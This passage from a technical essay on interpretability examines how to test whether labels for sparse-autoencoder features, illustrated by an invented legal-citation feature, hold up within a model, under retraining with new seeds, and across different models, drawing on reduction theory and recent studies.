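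A claim about other models must also specify how to find the feature in each one. "Every model in this family has a citation feature" is hard to refute, because after a failed search someone can always propose another layer or dictionary. A better claim, which a single model could refute, is that in the published dictionary for each model's middle layer, the feature whose activations correlate best with those of feature 4,217 will meet the same 90% standard.

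### Seven tests from reduction theory

Nagel's conditions for reduction and the limits of the temperature law together suggest seven tests for such a claim. The philosophers were writing about theories, so applying their work to features of networks is an extrapolation.

1. Researchers can identify each side of the link without the other. The conduction electrons in copper at 300 K have the mean kinetic energy of a gas at more than 32,000 K. Someone who had no thermometer and calculated temperature from kinetic energy would record 32,000 K and see nothing wrong. For the citation feature, the librarian takes the place of the thermometer. Some features will fail this test under any label, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may use coherent concepts that have no natural human description. Such a failure counts against the label, but it does not show that the feature is noise.

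2. The link holds in every direction the claim asserts. Checking only gases in equilibrium would miss both the gas out of equilibrium, which has a mean kinetic energy but no temperature, and the fixed spins, which have a temperature but no kinetic energy. For a feature, measuring precision takes a sample of its firings at all strengths, and measuring recall takes a sample of the concept's cases that someone gathered without using the feature.

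3. Researchers state the domain before they test. Needham recounts how the chemist Marcelin Berthelot defended the principle that reactions always go in the direction that releases heat. Sulphuric acid and ice combine and get colder. Berthelot divided the process into the melting of the ice, which was "physical" and therefore exempt, and a chemical part that did release heat. Pierre Duhem objected that this division existed only in the mind. In the same way, someone who had claimed the kinetic law for all bodies in equilibrium could not exempt metals after seeing the figures for copper. Nor can researchers exempt small models after a label has failed in one.

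4. The concept's laws carry over to the feature. Kuipers suggests that for gases, "warmer than" is the same relation as "has a higher mean kinetic energy than". The stiff oscillator that took in heat from one with less kinetic energy shows that this does not hold for solids. The laws of legal citation are humbler. One is that a page number follows the volume number and the abbreviated title. If the feature is the model's concept of a citation, raising its activation by hand after "410 U.S." should make a page number more probable, and removing it should make one less probable.

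5. Sameness is transitive. Helium at 861 K has the same mean kinetic energy as the deuterium nuclei in heavy water at 300 K, and that water is in thermal equilibrium with helium at 300 K. If equal kinetic energy meant equal temperature, both samples of helium would have the same temperature. Likewise, if the citation feature of model A is the same as model B's, and B's is the same as C's, then A's must be the same as C's. Resemblance above some cut-off does not guarantee this, so researchers need to compare A with C directly.

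6. The link succeeds on systems that played no part in setting it up. Ten more flasks of dilute gas would have supported the kinetic law, while one copper wire would have refuted it as a law for all bodies. For labels, a model from another developer is a harder test than a close relative of the home model. Even a small change of text can be revealing. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

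7. The mapping is simple enough that it could have failed. The kinetic law uses one constant, 0.129 meV per kelvin, for every kind of particle. A physicist could rescue it in heavy water at 300 K by using 0.37 for deuterium and 0.21 for oxygen. Both would then give the right temperature, but only because the physicist chose the constants to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar complaint by C. Ulises Moulines, that two theories may fit together mathematically by chance without the fit telling us anything about the world.

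*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the danger of a flexible mapping for neural networks. It studies causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a mapping between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables such that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. The paper proves that if the mapping may be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be mapped to every algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then recover the input from the state and do the algorithm's computation itself.

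Their experiments support this. One task was to identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With nonlinear mappings, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also argues, on philosophical grounds, that with no limits on the translation, "every neural network implements every algorithm".

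Restricting researchers to linear mappings removes the problem, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do not always store information linearly, so the restriction may miss concepts that a network uses. A label on a single feature is about as simple as a mapping can be. The mapping becomes more flexible when researchers combine several features or search a whole dictionary for the best match, since the best of 32,768 candidates will fit the search passages fairly well by luck alone. Researchers can guard against this by scoring the best match on new passages. They can also run the whole procedure on a model with random weights, where it should fail, because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, automatic scores for labels can be high even on random structure.

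### Five ways for a finding to carry over

Two features in different models can be the same in one respect and different in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers this problem for attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from other tokens while processing one. Suppose heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in one model track noun phrases. This gives no reason to expect the same of heads 1 and 2 in another model, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

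Trott proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over instead. The examples in the table apply them to the invented citation feature.

| Axis | What the components share | Possible claim about citation features in two models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Removing either feature makes page numbers less probable inside citations |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Both appear after about 5 billion tokens of training text |
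| Positional | Their absolute or relative depth | Both are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Both depend on an earlier feature for abbreviations |
| Configurational | Their geometry | Both occupy corresponding regions of activation space |

Trott thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, and that agreement on the others adds confidence. This seems right for labels, because two features could appear at the same time and depth and still respond to different things.

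To try out the developmental and positional axes, Trott chose a very simple component, a head that directs attention to the immediately preceding token. The models came from the Pythia family and had 14, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. All had the same training data, and each size came in nine versions that differed only in the seed, the random starting point of training. Trott gave them sentences from ten English stories at 16 points during training and calculated, for each head and sentence,

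R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i,i−1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to the token before it. A head with R = 1 attends only to the preceding token.

In all four sizes, strong heads of this kind emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Curves that all start low and rise once will correlate highly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence than the coefficients. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads had somewhat higher values of R.

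The heads' position was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their positions agreed little across model sizes. The claim that these heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens held across seeds and sizes, but the claim that they are in layer 3 failed when only the seed changed.

The study did not settle the functional question, because Trott classified heads by where they attended and did not remove any to see what changed. It was also an easy case, as Trott acknowledges, because knowing the previous token is useful to any model that predicts the next one. Trott expects findings to generalise best when a component's function is this close to the training task and does not come from an abstract human category. Legal citation is a human category, so the success with these heads is only weak evidence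 that a label like "legal citation" will carry over.

### Calculating the failure rate

The failure rate of a set of labels is the share of those that pass in the home model but not in the target model. Suppose researchers sample 200 features at random from a home dictionary and carry their labels over to one target model.

| Stage | Features left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 200 | |
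| Label passes in the home model | 150 | 75% |
| Feature has a partner in the target model | 90 | 60% |
| Partner tracks the concept | 60 | 67% |
| Partner also has the same effect on the output | 30 | 50% |

The 30 survivors are 15% of the features sampled, 20% of those that passed at home and 33% of those with partners. The 15% estimates the share of the home dictionary whose labels work in both models. The 20% is the chance that a label that works at home also works in the target model, so the failure rate as defined here is 80%. This calculation excludes the 50 features that failed at home because their labels were already wrong there. The 33% is useful to someone who already has a matched pair and wants to know whether to trust the old label. It would be misleading as a general success rate because it leaves out the 60 features with no partner in the target model.

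The failure rate also depends on the strength of the claim. The law firm that uses its citation feature only to find passages for a clerk does not need the partner feature to have the same effect on the output. For that purpose, 60 of the 150 labels pass, a failure rate of 60%.

With a sample this small, chance matters too. The 95% confidence interval for 30 successes out of 150 is about 14% to 27%, so the failure rate could plausibly be anything from 73% to 86%. That range reflects only chance in which features the researchers sampled. The study has only one target model, however many features it includes, so the range gives no information about a third model. With several targets, researchers should treat each model as a single unit, because features from the same model may succeed or fail together. Joshi and colleagues faced the same problem with claims from the same paper, and calculated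 their intervals by resampling whole papers.

### Thresholds and weights

A feature's firing threshold can decide whether its label passes. In a hypothetical test text of a million tokens, 1,000 belong to legal citations. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the feature fires on 2,000 tokens, including 900 from citations, so its precision is 45% and its recall is 90%. With a threshold of 2, it fires on 500 tokens, including 480 from citations, so its precision is 96% and its recall is 48%. The one-way claim that citations activate the feature passes at the lower threshold, and the one-way claim that activity indicates a citation passes at the higher one. The two-way claim fails at both. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing these results could report success for either one-way claim.

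Researchers can use the same rule to choose the threshold in the target model, such as taking the value that gives 90% precision on a separate set of passages. They can't rely on the same number, 2, because activations in the target model may be on a different scale.

Filters and pass marks affect the final figure just as much. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features fire on new text that resembles their known examples. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new passages based on 15 that activated it, then counted how many of the new passages also activated it. They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 and kept 2,061, dropping those with too few examples in 2 million tokens of text and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Of the features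 they kept, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard prediction test. Among these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Therefore, 6% or 1.7% of well-labelled features are unreliable, depending on the pass mark, and both figures describe only the fifth of the sample that passed the filter. Verdicts on single features are also uncertain because each feature was tested on just ten passages. A feature that fires on five of them could have a true firing rate between about 24% and 76%.

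The method is also limited as a test of labels. Tian and colleagues left labels out so that a poor description would not make a good feature look bad. But if all the examples for a "legal citation" feature came from Supreme Court cases, the new passages would probably resemble them, and the feature could get a perfect score without being tested on statutes.

Finally, researchers have to decide whether every feature counts equally. Suppose the 150 features that passed in the home model fire a million times in some text, and the 30 survivors account for 600,000 of those firings. The survival rate is 20% if every feature counts equally and 60% if features are weighted by how often they fire. The 20% figure suits someone compiling a catalogue of features, while the 60% figure suits someone who reads ordinary text with the labels switched on and wants to know how often the displayed label is right.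 Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often a feature fires and how reliably it fires (−0.06), which suggests that weighting might change little within a home model. However, their filter had already removed the rarest features, and they did not study transfer to other models. Both averages can also miss the failure of an important but rare feature. If the law firm also relied on a feature for invented case names, which might fire once in a million tokens, that feature's failure would barely change either figure.

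## Testing the label inside the model where the feature was found

A label that fails in its home model has nothing worth carrying to another, so testing starts there. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the concept in writing without looking at the feature, and have someone who cannot see the activations mark its cases.
2. Sample text across the feature's whole range of activation, including zero.
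3. Measure precision and recall.
4. Repeat the measurement on text from a different source.
5. Run the same procedure on a null model, such as a network with random weights, and compare the scores.

### Precision, recall and rare concepts

Suppose the librarian marks 1,000 of a million tokens as parts of legal citations. In this new invented test, feature 4,217 is active on 600 of them and on 400 other tokens. Of its 1,000 firings 600 are correct, so precision is 60%. It fires on 600 of the 1,000 citation tokens, so recall is also 60%. Yet someone who reads only the strongest firings may see a perfect label:

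| Firings, by strength | Number | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Middle | 350 | 280 | 80% |
| Weakest | 600 | 270 | 45% |

To save work, the librarian could check 50 firings from each band, then weight each band's precision by the number of firings in that band. A plain average of the three precisions is 75%, but it gives the 50 strongest firings as much weight as the 600 weakest.

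Recall is harder to measure because the 400 missed citation tokens are scattered among the 999,000 tokens on which the feature is inactive. A random sample of 1,000 inactive tokens would contain only 0.4 missed citation tokens on average. A published index of cases would be a better source of citations to check.

The usual prediction test barely measures recall. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model distinguish 50 activating sequences from 50 random inactive ones. If this test were applied to single tokens, with a judge that never misidentifies a citation, feature 4,217 would score about 80%, because the judge would get 30 of the 50 active tokens and all 50 inactive tokens right. If the text instead contained 10,000 citation tokens and the feature still fired on the same 1,000 tokens, recall would drop to 6%. The score would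 stay at about 80%, because 50 random inactive tokens would include an average of only about 0.5 missed citations.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common the concept is. Let b be the share of tokens that belong to the concept, r the recall, and f the rate at which the feature fires on everything else. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the example, r is 0.6 and f is 400/999,000, or about 0.0004. In newspapers, where citations are ten times rarer, a million tokens contain 100 citation tokens. The feature fires on 60 of them and on about 400 other tokens, so precision falls to 60/460, or 13%, even though the feature hasn't changed. In court filings, where citations are ten times more common than in the example, precision rises to 94%. The same label would meet a 90% precision standard on court filings and fall far short of it on newspapers. A claim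 that covers both kinds of text has to fix their proportions in advance or report precision for each separately.

Either measure alone also favours the wrong labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, since every firing is on an animal. The label "dog" has perfect recall, since the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" does well on both. (Their paper swaps the names of the two measures, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) They also tested whether 18 metrics drop when someone randomly deletes half of the marks showing where a concept appears, or adds false ones. Five passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. Perhaps the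 most common check, showing people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits, did not pass.

### Absorption and splitting

Some missed cases follow from the way SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the first letters of words, which are easy to define without looking at a network. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, feature 6,510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

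Feature 1,085 supplied the missing information. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as that of feature 6,510, but its activation on "short" was about five times as high, so the contributions were similar. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing it had little effect, however, once Chanin and colleagues had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. They use the term "absorption" for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then stays inactive on the specific cases.

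The SAE's loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Two separate features have activations that add up to 2, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same model activations with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Because "short" always starts with S, this lower penalty is available every time "short" occurs. In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues made a general concept occur in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a feature for the general concept that was inactive whenever the specific one was present. Its precision was perfect and its recall, on these figures, was 80%.

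In feature splitting, by contrast, a concept is divided between features that are each easy to recognise. Another Gemma Scope dictionary had one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Neither alone matches "starts with L", but checking whether either is active comes much closer. If feature 4,217 covered only court cases and another feature covered statutes, the law firm could monitor both. Absorption is harder to correct for because nobody knows in advance which words the feature will miss. A citation feature might be inactive on the most famous Supreme Court cases because each has its own feature.

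Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries fire less reliably on text resembling their known examples. The model may still have the concept when a feature's recall is low. In Chanin and colleagues' study, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with the correct answers supplied, identified first letters better than the best single feature of any SAE.

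### FADE's four scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, automate much of the testing with four scores, using a language model as the judge.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. The judge writes passages from the label alone, and the researchers compare how strongly the feature activates on these and on random natural passages. They pair each written passage with each natural one. If the written passage has the higher activation in a share q of the pairs, clarity is |2q − 1|. A score of 0 means the two groups are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are completely separated.

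The researchers measure responsiveness by applying the same formula to natural text. They sample passages that activate the feature most strongly and others that activate it less, and the judge rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each. They discard the partly present passages and compare the other two groups.

Purity uses the same rated passages to measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average of the precisions at each step as the threshold is lowered, weighted by the recall gained at that step.

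Faithfulness measures an effect on the output. While the model continues random passages, the researchers set the feature to a range of values and the judge counts the continuations that contain the concept. If R₀ is that share with the feature switched off and R_max the largest share at any setting, then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with negative results counted as zero. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the best setting, the score is 0.2.

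The scores can distinguish a bad label from a bad feature. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it mentioned belts. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Another feature responded to the word "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity. No small change to the label's wording would fix that.

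None of the four measures can replace precision and recall in ordinary text. Purity, like precision, depends on the mix of passages, and drawing many of them from the strongest activations makes the concept look more common than it is. Discarding partial matches also removes awkward cases such as "Id. at 12".

Faithfulness is usually the lowest of the four scores. For one dictionary of about 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues report averages of 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness, 0.69 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. Faithfulness may be low partly because the test is demanding, since a feature can affect the next word without changing what a whole passage is about. Features that suppress a concept also get no credit. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a narrower test. They picked features whose weights pointed to a tight cluster of output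 tokens, switched each off in the passage where it was most active, and measured the change in the model's raw score for its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. Because they selected the features for this property, the result does not extend to typical features.

### How much text a test needs

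Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as the inverse of machine learning. Labelling searches for a concept that matches a given part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that matches given labels. They write f(x) for the activation of a neuron or SAE feature on input x, and c(x) for the probability that a concept is present in x. The chosen label is the candidate concept whose c is most similar to f on a set of test inputs, using precision, recall or another similarity metric.

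The parallel lets them borrow results about how far a score on a sample can stray from the true value. For precision and recall, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. For precision n is the number of firings in the sample, and for recall it is the number of the concept's cases. To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 738 cases. If one token in a thousand belongs to a citation, that takes about 738,000 tokens of random text, and ten times as many if citations are ten times rarer.

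Choosing the best of C candidate labels requires more cases, because δ/C replaces δ. With 1,000 candidates, the requirement rises to about 2,120 cases per label, and the chosen label's true score is then within ten points of the best available.

A metric that needs few samples to estimate can still be useless. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, needed the fewest samples of the metrics compared. In one simulation, the concept is present in one input in a thousand, and the neuron fires on 5% of inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. Accuracy is 95%, but precision, the share of the neuron's firings where the concept is present, is only 1.8%. A neuron that never fired would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

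To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw many new datasets from the original one, allowing repeated examples, and label the neuron using each dataset. This produces a set of plausible labels instead of one. For neurons in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the most frequent label came up in 79% of runs on average with one labelling method and 67% with another. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, if that concept is on the candidate list and scores higher than the other candidates by a fixed margin.

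Every run uses inputs from the same original dataset and inherits its peculiarities, so the runs are not quite the independent experiments that the proof assumes. If the dataset consists of Supreme Court opinions, for example, none of the runs will include newspaper text.

### A second source of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how relying on a single source of text can mislead. BERT is an early language model from Google, and a "neuron" in the paper is one of the 768 numbers that its final layer uses to summarise a sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern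 was convincing enough that someone who had used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences, some containing the top sentences for one of 25 neurons and others chosen at random, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences but in only 14% of the random groups. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 patterns on average.

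Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. Sentences from the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space, and similar sentences cluster together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but they come from a different cluster in each dataset. Some directions did track a word's frequency steadily, but often in only one dataset.

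Ranking sentences separately in each dataset also hides differences in activation strength. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of dataset pairs. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top-ten sentence from the other. A threshold fixed in advance for all datasets would have excluded some of the competing patterns before anyone labeled them.

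The study covered one model and looked only at the strongest activations, so its percentages are weak evidence about SAE features in current models. A later paper, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), suggests that neurons which promote one particular next word may escape the illusion. It drew each neuron's top examples from at least two kinds of text, but concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. A test of the citation label should therefore measure recall and the rate of false firings separately on court filings, newspapers and web pages. If only precision changes, the base rate may account for it, but if recall and the rate of false firings change as well, the feature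 itself responds differently to the new text.

### Comparison with a null model

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in BERT's space, and the annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting groups, about as often as for neurons. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron was special.

Searching for the best match creates a similar problem. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined about 2,300 neurons in a model for tabular data, using hospital records and treating diagnostic codes as concepts. For each of four prediction tasks, they selected the neuron and code with the best combination of two scores. One score was selectivity, the share of the neuron's total association with all the codes that came from the選 selected code. In two tasks, the best pairs had selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62, which were unlikely to be due to chance.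 In a third, the best pair had a selectivity of 0.53, but its p-value was 0.89 after correction for the number of pairs searched. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful for codes arranged in a hierarchy.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used untrained models as a harder control. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to predict which tokens activated them. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. The scores fell to about chance in a separate control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random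 vector, which left the network with no consistent information about the token's identity.

A random network can yield good labels because it still receives real text. Suppose a list of activations x is a sum of a few word directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the words. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, for which Heap and colleagues offer only small simulations.

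A label can be accurate even in a network that has learned nothing, as when a feature active only on the token "U.S." is labeled "U.S." The control undermines the inference from a high score to a concept acquired in training, but Heap and colleagues say it does not show that trained networks lack such concepts. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. They mention earlier work on chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

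For legal citations, the librarian's test should be more discriminating than an automatic score. A feature for the token "U.S." also fires on "the U.S. economy", which lowers its precision as a citation detector. A fair comparison sets feature 4,217 against the random network's best citation feature, found by searching that network's whole dictionary in the same way. If feature 4,217 clearly does better on new text, the structure of the words alone does not explain its success.

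Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the version that came closest to normal, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its starting point. With one SAE design, the labels for these features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This is a weak null model, because a direction at that limit is 0.8 times the random one plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training chooses. Training also sets when the feature fires. When they fixed the input weights at random, so that training could adjust only the threshold and the output direction, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. But this restriction made reconstruction worse, and in another SAE design it cut the share of the activations' variation that the SAE explained from 85% to 60%.

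They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, to check which ones an SAE would find. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but they recovered almost only the most common directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still have no feature for a rare concept such as an invented case name.

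## Retraining the sparse autoencoder on the same model

An SAE starts training from random weights, so retraining it on the same activations with a different seed produces a different dictionary. But the claim that every model in some class has, in its dictionary, a feature active exactly on legal citations assumes that each model has only one dictionary. If the legal-citation feature in one dictionary has no counterpart in another from the same model, its label may describe one training run of the SAE more than it describes the model.

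Two laboratories that measure the kinetic energy of the nuclei in heavy water at 300 K will get the same values, within experimental error, so physicists know what they are comparing with temperature. Researchers first have to establish that a feature returns when the SAE is retrained on the same model, because otherwise they could not interpret a failure to find it in another model. The two models might differ, or the SAE might have divided up the target model's activations in another way, as it could have done on a second run in the home model. Retraining also provides a baseline. If only 30% of a dictionary's features return when the seed changes, a match rate of 25% with another model is not much evidence that the models differ.

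### Pairing features one to one

A feature's number is arbitrary, so researchers compare directions instead. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then look for the one-to-one matching with the highest total. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, writes this as

π* = arg max over π of Σₖ cos(dₖ, d′_π(k))

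where dₖ is the direction of feature k in one dictionary, d′ stands for directions in the other, and π is a way of pairing them off. Trying every pairing would be hopeless even for small dictionaries, but a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

The best total can require giving up the best single pair. Take two features, A1 and A2, from one dictionary and two, B1 and B2, from another, with these cosines:

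| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.20. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.55, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

Every feature gets a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also need a cut-off, and most use a cosine of 0.7. This is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with any given direction. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that both match a third could be perpendicular to each other.

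### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and only the random seed differed. They matched the features once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

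The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features by this rule. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The cosines fell into two clusters, one for pairs of close counterparts and one for pairs of largely unrelated features.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One in the first Pythia dictionary was labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 on a prediction test. Its partner in the second dictionary, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show a well-labelled feature with a poor partner, so it doesn't tell us how often this happens. It shows that a citation feature can pass a label test in the first dictionary and still have no counterpart after retraining.

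The share of features with a counterpart in another run rises only slowly as more seeds are added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that appeared in more runs tended to have better labels, although some found only once also scored highly.

The overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in Top-k SAEs that keep more features active, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation shared more features than Top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of small SAEs trained with this penalty had reported that more than 90% of features were shared on GPT-2. Using the same seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE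 in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which probably made it easier for another group to match features between neighbouring layers.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even stronger effect of k, the number of features that a Top-k SAE keeps active. They trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia 70M at each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At that setting, nearly four fifths of the features hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

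They also looked for signs of stability that a researcher could measure in a single run. The best sign was having close neighbours in the same dictionary, which surprised them because they had expected isolated directions to return most reliably. By combining this measure with five others, such as how often a feature fires, they could rank a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. A researcher with only one dictionary could use this to estimate which labels are at risk, but not to confirm any of them.

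### Unstable features and the space they share

Two or three seeds are too few to estimate the probability that a feature returns when an SAE is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that feature's direction. The average probability was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Roughly half returned in at least 95% of runs and were classed as "stable", while about a tenth returned in 5% or fewer and were classed as "unstable".

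Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the SAE's copy of the activations and measured the damage to the copy and to the model's next-word predictions. Unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for each stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm than removing the stable ones. The damage was averaged over ordinary text, so a particular unstable feature could still matter in the few passages where it fires.

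Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. An unstable feature was more likely to respond to words starting with "Tro", and a stable one to phrases such as "no longer". A label like "legal citation" seems closer to the stable kind, but the Supreme Court example from Pythia shows that such a label doesn't guarantee a stable feature.

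Retraining also reveals a failure that label scores don't show. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many labels still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

If unstable features were pure noise, they would point anywhere. Gerasimov and colleagues found instead that the unstable features from different runs lie largely in the same part of the activation space. A small example shows how the individual features can all fail to match while the space they cover stays the same. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

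(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each run gives three perpendicular directions of length one. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other never exceeds 0.67, so no pair matches under the 0.7 rule. The runs therefore share a subspace (a space inside a larger one) but have different bases (sets of directions that span it).

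Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the corresponding features covered partly the same space in each run.

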